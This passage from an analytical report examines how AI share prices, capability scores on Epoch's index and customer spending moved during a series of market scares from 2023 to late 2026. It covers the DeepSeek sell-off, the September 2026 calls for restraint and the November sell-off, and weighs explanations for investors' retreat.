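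Developers' own records could show whether investors foresaw a technical limit or caused the slowdown themselves by cutting funding. If they caused it, the return on compute would be unchanged, as it would be under deliberate restraint, and the funding cut would have come before compute growth slowed.

A retreat by investors can even help users for a while. Odlyzko wrote in 2002 that people should treat the surplus long-distance fibre as a free resource. If cloud companies built too many data centres, they might likewise rent out the spare capacity cheaply, and customers could use more AI while its suppliers' shares collapsed. The low prices would probably not last as long as they did with fibre, because fibre stays useful for decades while AI chips become outdated within years.

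## How did investors and users react to earlier AI scares?

AI shares have fallen several times since late 2024 on worrying news about the technology, but progress has not slowed after any of these falls. Growth in AI use did slow after the August 2025 fall. The longest stretch in which the best models hardly improved was in 2023, and AI shares rose sharply throughout it.

### The plateau of 2023

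OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Almost a year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the record with 126.5. Epoch AI gives 90% ranges of 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus. If the two errors are independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 6, which would have been a normal year's gain for models of that kind. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same tests are used for both scores. That would narrow the range and make it more likely that the plateau was real.

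People who used weaker models saw more improvement. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score rose from 113 to 118 between June and November 2023. The best open-weight models rose from 110 to 118 between February and December. These scores also have wide error ranges, but the rest of the field seems to have been catching up while the record score stayed the same.

Investors were not discouraged, and the share price of Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, more than tripled between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It rose 24% on 25 May 2023 alone, after the company forecast quarterly sales of about $11 billion, roughly 50% more than analysts had expected.

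Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about a tenth that June, causing brief alarm. Some commentators wondered whether the novelty had worn off, but the school holidays were also starting. By November OpenAI was reporting 100 million weekly users.

Anyone who compared the leading models at the time could see that GPT-4 had no clear successor, although they could not have seen the plateau on Epoch's index, because its scale is partly defined by the score of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Shareholders had little reason to care, because most firms had not yet tried a model as good as GPT-4, so chip sales could grow for a long time without a better one. An investor who sold because models had stopped improving would have been roughly right about the technology but would have missed the tripling of Nvidia's share price. The record score on the index then started to rise again, reaching 130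 by June 2024.

### The "scaling wall" of late 2024

The November 2024 scare was about the returns from scaling. On 9 November the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said publicly that the gains from ever larger pretraining runs had levelled off.

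OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February. It scores 137.6 on the index, 11.4 points above GPT-4 after almost two years. The trend for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, predicts a gain of 11.7. On this measure, pretrained models were improving about as fast as they had since GPT-4, and the disappointment came from comparing Orion with the much larger leap before that. But GPT-4.5 was also OpenAI's largest model yet, and the reports may well have been right that each extra unit of compute was producing smaller gains, which the index doesn't measure.

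They were a poor guide to AI as a whole. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its big new model, it was already 5 points behind the company's reasoning model o1, which had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier.

Nvidia's shares fell by less than 2% on the Monday after The Information's report, and they closed at a record on 6 January. Three months after the report they were down about 10%, because of the DeepSeek sell-off in late January. ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in December to 400 million in February.

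Investors may have stayed calm because they understood that reasoning models gave developers another use for chips, or because they were waiting for a hyperscaler to cut its budget, which none did. Their calm doesn't prove that they had recognized the reports as misleading.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

The next scare was that efficiency was improving too fast. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that leaves out research, failed experiments and staff. On 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model, at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. If developers could build and run models this good so cheaply, they might need far fewer chips.

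DeepSeek's models were nearly as good as they seemed. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index, 3 points behind o1, which was about two and a half months of progress at the pace of the time. V3 was about 2 points behind the best non-reasoning model.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. DeepSeek's V3 model and its training cost had been public for a month, and its R1 model for a week. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart. Users had noticed before the stock market reacted, and their downloads may have drawn investors' attention.

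Nvidia's shares regained 9% the next day and were within 2% of their old price by 20 February. Three months after the fall, they were more than a fifth below that price, but by then President Trump's tariffs had hit the whole market and the US government had restricted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China. The shares passed their old price in June. Reuters later called the sell-off a "short-lived hiccup" for AI investors.

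ChatGPT use kept growing, from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 700 million in early August. The hyperscalers also did not conclude that they needed fewer chips. By September 2026, BofA Global Research expected combined capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to reach about $795 billion that year and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters.

The sellers had assumed that cheaper AI would mean less spending on chips, which is true only if customers don't increase their use enough to offset the lower price. At a twenty-seventh of the price, they would have to use 27 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. The boom in capital spending shows that the feared collapse in orders never came, but not that customers increased their use that much, because developers were also buying chips to train larger models. The episode also makes later falls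 in chip shares harder to interpret, since they can follow news that AI is progressing faster as well as news that it is slowing.

### August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to a cool reception. Many users wanted the older GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Later that month, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, drew attention for its finding that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from their generative AI projects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI.

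The first of two worries, that models had stopped getting much better, was wrong. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which was 2.5 points above the record from two months earlier and in line with the trend. The record then stalled for a while.

| Date | Record-setting model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
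| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |

For more than three months after GPT-5, the record rose by only 0.3 points, when the trend predicted about 4. In early November, a sceptic could have pointed to this flat stretch, but a month later the record was back on trend.

The worry about company projects had more substance, but it was about firms' returns rather than the models' ability. The MIT team drew on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, which is thin evidence for such a widely quoted figure. It also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription, so an official project can fail at a firm whose employees use AI every day.

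On 19 August, Nvidia's shares fell 3.5%, and shares in Palantir, a data-analysis company whose share price had risen enormously, fell 9%. Three months later, Nvidia's share price was slightly higher than before the fall.

Growth in use did slow this time. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI hardly changed between August and November. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown by 75% in the six months to August, but took almost seven months to grow by another 29%, to 900 million. Some of the growth went instead to Google's Gemini app, which rose from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in the autumn, so growth in consumers' total use of AI slowed less than ChatGPT's.

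Of these episodes, this one comes closest to investors noticing a slowdown early. But Ramp's index had already slipped once in June, two months before the sell-off. Anyone who sold Nvidia at the close on 19 August because firms were losing enthusiasm would have been right that adoption would weaken in the autumn, but would have missed a gain of about 6% over the next three months. Adoption sped up again in December.

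### The software sell-off of early 2026

In early 2026, investors sold shares in software companies because they feared that AI was becoming too good. At the end of January, Anthropic released add-ons, including one for legal work, for Claude Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16%. Traders called the wider sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is software sold by subscription.

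The investors were right that AI was improving quickly. Epoch's record score rose from 155.1 in December to 161.7 in late April, about 1.5 points more than expected from the trend. But investors were also making the much stronger prediction that customers would replace their existing software with AI.

That fear persisted into late May, nearly four months after the worst day, when Ramp's economist was still arguing against it in *Why AI Isn’t Killing SaaS Yet* (Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian, 2026). Kharazian thought the story was overblown and that many older software firms might prove more resilient than people expected. Businesses were buying more AI, and Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers had doubled that winter. But a firm can pay for Claude and keep its accounting software, so growth in AI use doesn't show whether software companies were losing customers.

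This episode helps explain what happened in September, when shares in the same software companies moved in the opposite direction, but it doesn't count as a fall in AI shares.

### The calls for restraint in September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive published the call to slow down on Saturday 12 September. Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk soon agreed. Investors also learned that weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027.

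On Monday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 large chip companies, fell by 5.86%. All 30 fell, and it was the index's worst day since 1 July, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026). Nvidia lost 3.4%. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo. The delayed share sale may explain part of SoftBank's fall, because it would postpone a potential windfall for OpenAI's early backers (Choe, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*, 2026).

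Other companies gained. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.8%. In Choe's figures, Intuit, which makes accounting software, rose 5.5%, Adobe 5.3% and the design-software company Autodesk 7.8%. All three had fallen sharply earlier on fears of competition from AI.

The rise in software shares is better evidence of what investors were thinking than the fall in chip shares. Oil prices and bond yields were also rising that day, which could have pushed chip shares down without any news about AI, but it is much harder to see why they would have lifted Adobe. For at least that day, investors seem to have been betting that AI would improve more slowly.

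Erik Kratz, the investment manager who explained why chip suppliers had fallen hardest, told Reuters that the real danger was "regulatory overreaction" rather than slower development itself. Few investors were ready to give up on the boom, since the chip index was still up nearly 60% for the year after Monday's losses.

The rebound began at once. AMD, another chipmaker, had lost 4.4% on Monday, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*. On Tuesday morning it regained about three-quarters of that, judging by International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026) that the chip index was at 12,433 on 23 September, even after dropping 2% that day. Monday's loss of 692.72 points implies that the index was at about 11,820 before the calls, so within eight trading days it was about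 5% above that level.

Twelve weeks after the calls, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was 8% below its level on the Friday before the calls. It closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The calls are unlikely to be the reason. On 19 October the Nasdaq stood at 26,431, slightly above its level before the calls, although The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) described the previous week's losses as the largest since late June. The lasting losses came in November, which was expected to be the index's worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). By December the news was about OpenAI's revenue and, as Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI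 stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported, Nvidia chips that had ended up in China.

Nothing in the calls for restraint suggested that AI had reached a technical limit, and new models kept coming. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more versions of GPT-6 within a fortnight. Epoch's record kept rising into November, and Ramp's customers probably used many more tokens in October than in September. Their spending had been stalled since August, before anyone called for restraint.

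### How often did a slowdown follow?

AI shares fell in four of these episodes, counting the very small fall in November 2024. The table shows how far Epoch's record rose in the six months after the three that are at least six months old, and after the software sell-off. At the fast trend, it should rise by about 7 points in that time.

| Scare | Record that day | Record six months later | Gain |
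|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2024 | 136.6 | 147.1 | 10.4 |
| 27 January 2025 | 142.7 | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| 19 August 2025 | 150.0 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 February 2026 (software) | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The average gain is 7.2 points, almost exactly the trend. The gain after the DeepSeek fall looks low only because the six months ended eleven days before GPT-5 came out. Including GPT-5 would have raised that gain to 7.3 points.

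None of the three falls came before a slowdown in capability. It is too early to say whether the same is true of September 2026, although the records set since then make an immediate slowdown very unlikely. Growth in use weakened after one fall, in August 2025, and recovered within months.

Three cases are too few to show how reliable such falls are. If half of all AI scares were followed by slower progress, three misses in a row would still happen one time in eight. The periods in the table also overlap, so the cases are not fully independent. And these are the episodes people remember because they came with a striking story. The chip index fell at least as sharply on 1 July 2026 as after the calls for restraint, and including every such day would make the share of false alarms look even higher.

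AI capability has grown steadily since September 2024, so any fall in AI shares since then was a false alarm if the sellers feared a lasting slowdown in capability. These falls show that investors often become alarmed when progress is steady. Even a longer list of them couldn't show whether investors would also become alarmed before a real slowdown, because there hasn't been one in that period. The closest thing to a test came in 2023, when the best models barely improved for almost a year and investors kept buying.

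## Which came first in 2026, weaker demand or the investors' retreat?

Customers' spending on AI weakened before investors began to retreat. The American firms that spend most on AI spent less on it in August 2026 than in July. Ramp published the figures on 9 September, but the stock market still set new records in early October. When investors did start selling, their main stated worry was that the hyperscalers would soon cut their data-centre budgets. By early December there was still little sign of such cuts, so investors were either early or wrong about them.

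### A record four weeks after the bad news

For each signal, the table shows when the change happened, when the public found out, and how share prices moved next. The Nasdaq Composite includes most of the large American AI companies, but it also includes companies outside AI.

| What happened | When | When the public found out | What shares did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data's token price index peaked and began to fall | May | June | Chip shares fell on 1 July, but the Nasdaq rose 2.5% from July to September |
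| The heaviest AI spenders paid less | August | 9 September | Nasdaq up 1.9% in September, with a record on 6 October |
| Anthropic's revenue growth slowed | August and September | Early November | Nasdaq down 1.2% in the two weeks to 13 November |
| AI spending on Ramp reached a new high | October | 11 November | Nasdaq down 10% in the week to 20 November |
| Nvidia's revenue was double that of a year earlier | Quarter to 25 October | 17 November | Nasdaq down 10% in the same week |
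| Fund managers cut their technology holdings | Between the October and November surveys | 17 November | Shares had already been falling for a month |

Shares rose after the weakest spending figures and fell hardest after some of the strongest.

The pessimistic case was already public in early September. Roytburg reported Ramp's figures on the day they came out, along with Morgan Stanley's warning that young cloud companies could struggle to repay up to $300 billion of bonds if token prices kept falling. The companies had sold the bonds to build data centres before finding customers to rent them. Chip shares fell the following Monday, but that was after the calls for restraint, and they recovered within eight trading days. TMTPost's *美股收盘* reports that the Nasdaq rose in September and over the quarter, in which Microsoft's shares rose more than 37%.

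Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed on 6 October at 27,599.79, its second record in a row. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion.

The retreat began in mid-October. The Nasdaq fell 2.1% on 16 October, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). It fell 2.6% on 22 October, when AI shares pulled down markets around the world, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). These falls came five to six weeks after Ramp released its spending figures. Investors who thought the figures were important could have sold the same day, as investors did when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, so it is unlikely that they were reacting directly to the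 figures.

### What fund managers told Bank of America

Every month Bank of America asks professional investors how they have invested their clients' money. John (2026) reported for Reuters on 17 November that 169 investors managing a total of $461 billion had answered the latest survey. A net 12% were overweight in technology shares, down from 37% in October, the largest monthly drop since June 2006.

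A fund manager is overweight in technology if the fund has a higher percentage in technology than its benchmark, the standard mix of shares that clients compare it with, such as 35% against 30%. The net figure is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. If 45% are overweight, 33% are underweight and the rest match their benchmark, the net figure is 12%.

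The figure counts managers, not money, so a 25-point drop could mean that about 42 of the 169 went from overweight to neutral, or that about 21 went from overweight to underweight. Even after the drop, more managers were overweight than underweight. These managers can't have moved the market much on their own. If they had all shifted two percentage points of their assets out of technology, they would have sold about $9 billion of shares. By then Nvidia alone had lost well over $1 trillion of market value, as Tangermann reported in *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (2026). The survey is more useful as a sample of what large investors were thinking.

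*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds several answers to those in the Reuters report.

| Answer | November | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Net overweight in technology | 12% | 37% in October |
| Companies are investing too much | 38% | Highest on record |
| Companies should invest more | 16% | Lowest since May 2020 |
| At least one hyperscaler will announce a cut in capital spending within six months | 52% | |
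| Cash held, as a share of assets | 3.6% | 3.9% in October |
| A recession is coming | 3% | |

The 52% is a weaker forecast than it may seem. With 169 answers, sampling error alone is about seven or eight percentage points either way, so the true share could be below half. The question was also only about whether any one company would announce a cut. An investor who gave each of five hyperscalers an independent 13% chance of announcing one would put the chance of at least one announcement at just over 50%, and could still expect the five companies' combined spending to rise. Bank of America's own researchers had forecast in September that it would rise by more than a third in 2027.

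Managers had sold technology shares without losing confidence in shares generally. They held less cash than in October, and hardly any of them predicted a recession. But they worried about how companies were paying for AI. When asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% chose the hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit.

Reuters is right that the Nasdaq lost over 5% in October. The index fell 5.3%, from 26,861.06 on 30 September, in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed despite cooler inflation report* (2026), to 25,437 on 30 October. But Reuters was wrong to describe the index as "down a further 3% year to date". Two days after that report, and after more losses, ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) still showed it up 2.7% for the year. Reuters probably meant down 3% for the month. AI shares had given up most of the year's gains by then,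 but investors who had held the index since January had not lost money.

### Three stages of the fall

The nature of the decline changed, which is easiest to see by comparing the Nasdaq with two broader indexes. These are the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 from many industries.

| Index | 6 October to 13 November | 13 to 19 November | 20 November | 20 November to 2 December |
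|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | −8.9% | −5.0% | −5.3% | +9.2% |
| S&P 500 | −3.3% | −5.1% | −3.7% | +7.1% |
| Dow Jones | +1.6% | −6.2% | −1.9% | +6.5% |

The Nasdaq closed at 22,617.73 on 20 November, 18% below its level on 6 October. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) gives that Wednesday's close as 23,585.80, up 968.07 points since the previous Friday, and subtracting the gain gives the 20 November close.

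Until mid-November, investors were moving money out of technology and into other industries. They sold most heavily on 30 October. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* reported that Intel fell 28.6% that day, AMD 10.9% and Nvidia 4.2%. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each lost about 1.5%, slightly less than the S&P 500 did, while Coca-Cola and the oil company Chevron rose.

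This gap between chipmakers and their customers fits Luria's argument about a spending cut, which would save hyperscalers money and reduce chipmakers' sales. But Intel had a separate reason to fall. It had forecast sales of $15–16 billion for the next quarter, well below the $17.3 billion analysts expected, because its main market, personal computers, was slowing faster than it had thought. That forecast is weak evidence about demand for AI.

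The Nasdaq moved very little over the following fortnight, even though Anthropic reported that its growth had slowed, Democrats won control of Congress, and Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over a personal scandal that also raised questions about China. Nvidia's shares opened 14% lower before recovering to a loss of about 7%. The Nasdaq still finished that week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up*.

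Stocks then fell more broadly. Between 13 and 19 November the Dow lost more than the Nasdaq, whereas a worry confined to AI would have hurt the Nasdaq most. On the 19th, over 90% of S&P 500 companies fell. On 20 November the losses were again concentrated in AI, this time worldwide. Morningstar reported falls of 14.5% for SoftBank, 7% for Samsung and 5.9% for SK Hynix, another Korean maker of memory chips. ASML was down nearly 6%. Before trading opened in New York, Microsoft and Meta were also down more than 1%, although investors had treated both as safe during earlier AI scares.

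Nvidia reinstated Huang, and AI shares recovered just as abruptly, rallying on Monday 23 November. Troise reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) that the week was Wall Street's best in more than a year. On 1 December, the technology analyst Luke Lango argued in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) that if bad news no longer pushed prices to new lows, sellers must be running out.

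The next day investors were moving into health care, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026) reports that on 4 December technology shares fell 3.8% while health-care shares rose 1.6%. That left the Nasdaq 12% below its October record and 7% above its November low. So far in December, as in October, investors seem to be leaving technology but not the stock market.

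### Anthropic's shares go on sale

During the sell-off, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, surpassing the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83 each. They began trading on 19 November at over $111 and closed just above $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The next morning they traded at about $90.80, still 9% above the offer price.

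Still, the price had come down a long way. A draft prospectus leaked in late September had shown the company seeking a valuation of up to $2 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts its value at over $1.3 trillion at the first day's closing price, which implies about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. That was 45% below the September figure, while the Nasdaq had fallen only about 9% in the meantime. The company had hoped for up to $2 trillion, but nobody had paid that price, and companies often set a low offer price so that their shares rise on the first day. The cut was probably too large for either factor to explain fully.

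Anthropic's spending commitments help to explain why buyers cared so much about its growth. The company has promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it in the next five years. That is roughly $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. To keep these payments to no more than half its revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $180 billion a year, 2.6 times the current rate. It would get there in about eight months if revenue grew 47% a quarter, the average pace in the third quarter. At the 3.5% a month implied for the end of that quarter, it would take well over two years.

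Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that Anthropic would need "much higher growth rates" over the next two years to merit its valuation. Customer spending mattered to investors in this case, because they could see Anthropic's revenue and had to decide that week what the company was worth.

### Was there any sign of a peak?

Christopher Wood of Jefferies saw no compelling evidence on 20 November that the spending boom had peaked, and he had good reason. Three days earlier, Nvidia had reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year before. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia would be unlikely to commit that much more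 if it expected orders to fall sharply.

Nvidia's shares rose 2.3% in after-hours trading that evening, following a 28% sell-off, Phillips reported in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (2026). But by 21 November, *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated news summary from AiSeek, reported that they had fallen about 13% after the results.

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than last quarter, but the increase is less impressive than it looks because next quarter has an extra week.

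| | Quarter to 25 October | Next quarter (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130 billion | +12% |
| Weeks | 13 | 14 | |
| Revenue per week | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion | +4% |
| Gross margin | 74.9% | 71–72% | |
| Gross profit per week | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion | about the same |

Under Nvidia's forecast, weekly revenue would grow by about 4%, after growing 20% in a quarter, and gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of the chips) would hardly grow at all. Nvidia allows for an error of 3% either way in its revenue forecast, and companies often forecast cautiously so that they can beat the figure. The forecast also leaves out sales of data-centre chips to China. Investors could still read it as a sign of slower growth, though it doesn't show that the boom has peaked.

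The hyperscalers' capital spending is also forecast to keep rising, but more slowly. It rose by about 50% a year between 2022 and 2026. The September forecast of nearly $1.08 trillion for 2027 would be easily the highest total ever, but a rise of only about 36%. Even this optimistic forecast therefore implies slower growth for equipment makers, without any cut in spending.

In late October investors were complaining that the hyperscalers were spending too much. Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial blamed the selling on high AI spending, rising financing costs and slower growth in some hyperscalers' main businesses. Alphabet had reported its slowest advertising revenue growth in five quarters and Amazon its slowest online sales growth in three years, although Microsoft's cloud business had done better than expected. Slower advertising growth leaves Alphabet with less of its own money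 to pay for data centres, but it doesn't mean demand for AI is weaker.

Wood explained that a peak might come if Nvidia stopped financing the young cloud companies that buy its chips, as investors feared it would. By Nvidia's figures, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, about 71% more than a year earlier. Its other data-centre customers bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and accounted for over half of the growth. This group includes governments' suppliers, manufacturers and other ordinary businesses as well as the young cloud companies, so the total doesn't show how much Nvidia itself was funding.

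None of this contradicts Wood. But Nvidia's quarter ended before most of the sell-off, and customers order chips months in advance, so a peak in the autumn might not appear in its revenue until 2027.

### Four explanations

People have offered several reasons for the investors' retreat. Each predicts something about when shares should have fallen and which should have fallen most.

| Explanation | When shares should fall | Which shares should fall most |
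|---|---|---|
| Slower technical progress | After disappointing models or delays | Chipmakers and AI developers, while software companies threatened by AI gain |
| Weaker customer spending | After figures on spending or revenue | AI developers and the companies that rent computing power to them |
| Financing and political worries | After news about debt, elections or Nvidia's leadership | Companies that depend on borrowed money or on funding from one another |
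| Crowded positions unwinding | After any bad news, and then with little news at all | The most popular shares, which should also rebound sharply |

Slower technical progress is the weakest explanation for the fall in shares. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 169 to 174 while shares were falling. Investors had also ignored a real delay in September. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved its latest frontier model over safety concerns, on a day when the Nasdaq slipped by only 0.09%. The "slowdown fears" in Morningstar's headline were about spending on data centres. None of the investors and analysts quoted on the October and November falls mentioned models that had stopped improving.

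Weaker customer spending explains more, but mainly about what happened to the developers. It fits the lower price for Anthropic and the worries about OpenAI's revenue on 4 December. It doesn't fit the timing in the broader market, which set a record four weeks after Ramp's weak figures and had its worst falls after Ramp's figures had improved. If investors had been following customers closely, they should have been more worried in September than in November.

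Financing and political worries match what investors said. Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB listed high financing costs, excessive AI spending and possible legislation, and John attributed the October and November falls to worries about data-centre spending after the midterm elections. Such worries would also help explain why SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, lost more than twice as much as Samsung or ASML on 20 November. The rally after Huang's return fits too, if investors had feared that Nvidia would stop funding its customers under a new chief executive.

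High interest rates in general did not cause the investors' retreat. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 5.3% on 6 October, when the Nasdaq set its record, to 4.93% on 30 October, by which time the index had fallen nearly 8%. Lower yields should have helped shares. Worries about rising yields had also receded in Bank of America's survey. If financing was the problem, it must have been the risk of lending to AI companies in particular.

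Crowded positions best explain the speed. A position is crowded when many investors hold the same shares for the same reasons. If some sell, the price falls, and others sell to limit their losses or repay loans, which pushes the price down further. Fund managers told Bank of America that owning chip shares was the most crowded trade. The managers also held little cash, so they would have to sell shares of all kinds if clients withdrew money. This might be why the Dow fell so much between 13 and 19 November.

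The Nasdaq lost 5.3% on 20 November and then regained more than 8% in five trading days, and no news about AI use or budgets in those days could justify both moves. But crowding can't explain why investors started selling in October rather than September, because chip shares were popular in both months. The most likely trigger was the worries about financing and politics. Crowding and those worries together account for most of the retreat, although several of the largest falls also had causes specific to one company. These included Intel's forecast, Nvidia's scandal, and a critical report on AMD published the day before the global sell-off by a short-seller, an investor who profits if a share falls.

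### How much the order can prove

Investors' selling in October cannot have caused customers to spend less in August, unless customers had expected the sell-off. But the timing doesn't show that the weaker spending caused the selling.

Coincidence is a serious possibility. AI shares have fallen sharply on worrying news about once every four months since late 2024, counting the smaller falls. At that rate, the chance of a new fall starting in the 37 days between Ramp's September release and 16 October was about one in four, even if the release had no effect on investors. Token prices, the August bills, the calls for restraint and the bond warnings were all bad news that came before the retreat, and someone looking back could pick any of them as the start of the trouble.

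Price competition might also have caused both the stall in customers' spending and the investors' retreat. When OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, customers' bills stopped growing almost immediately. Investors may have taken longer to realise that lower prices would make it harder for developers to pay for the data centres they had promised to rent. In that case, spending stalled first only because a price cut affects bills sooner than five-year forecasts, and demand for AI need not have weakened. Token use on Ramp was still growing quickly in October.

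The investors' retreat could affect customers later. Wood thought that if Nvidia stopped supporting the young cloud companies, the most speculative demand would disappear, which should lower the price of computing power for everyone else.
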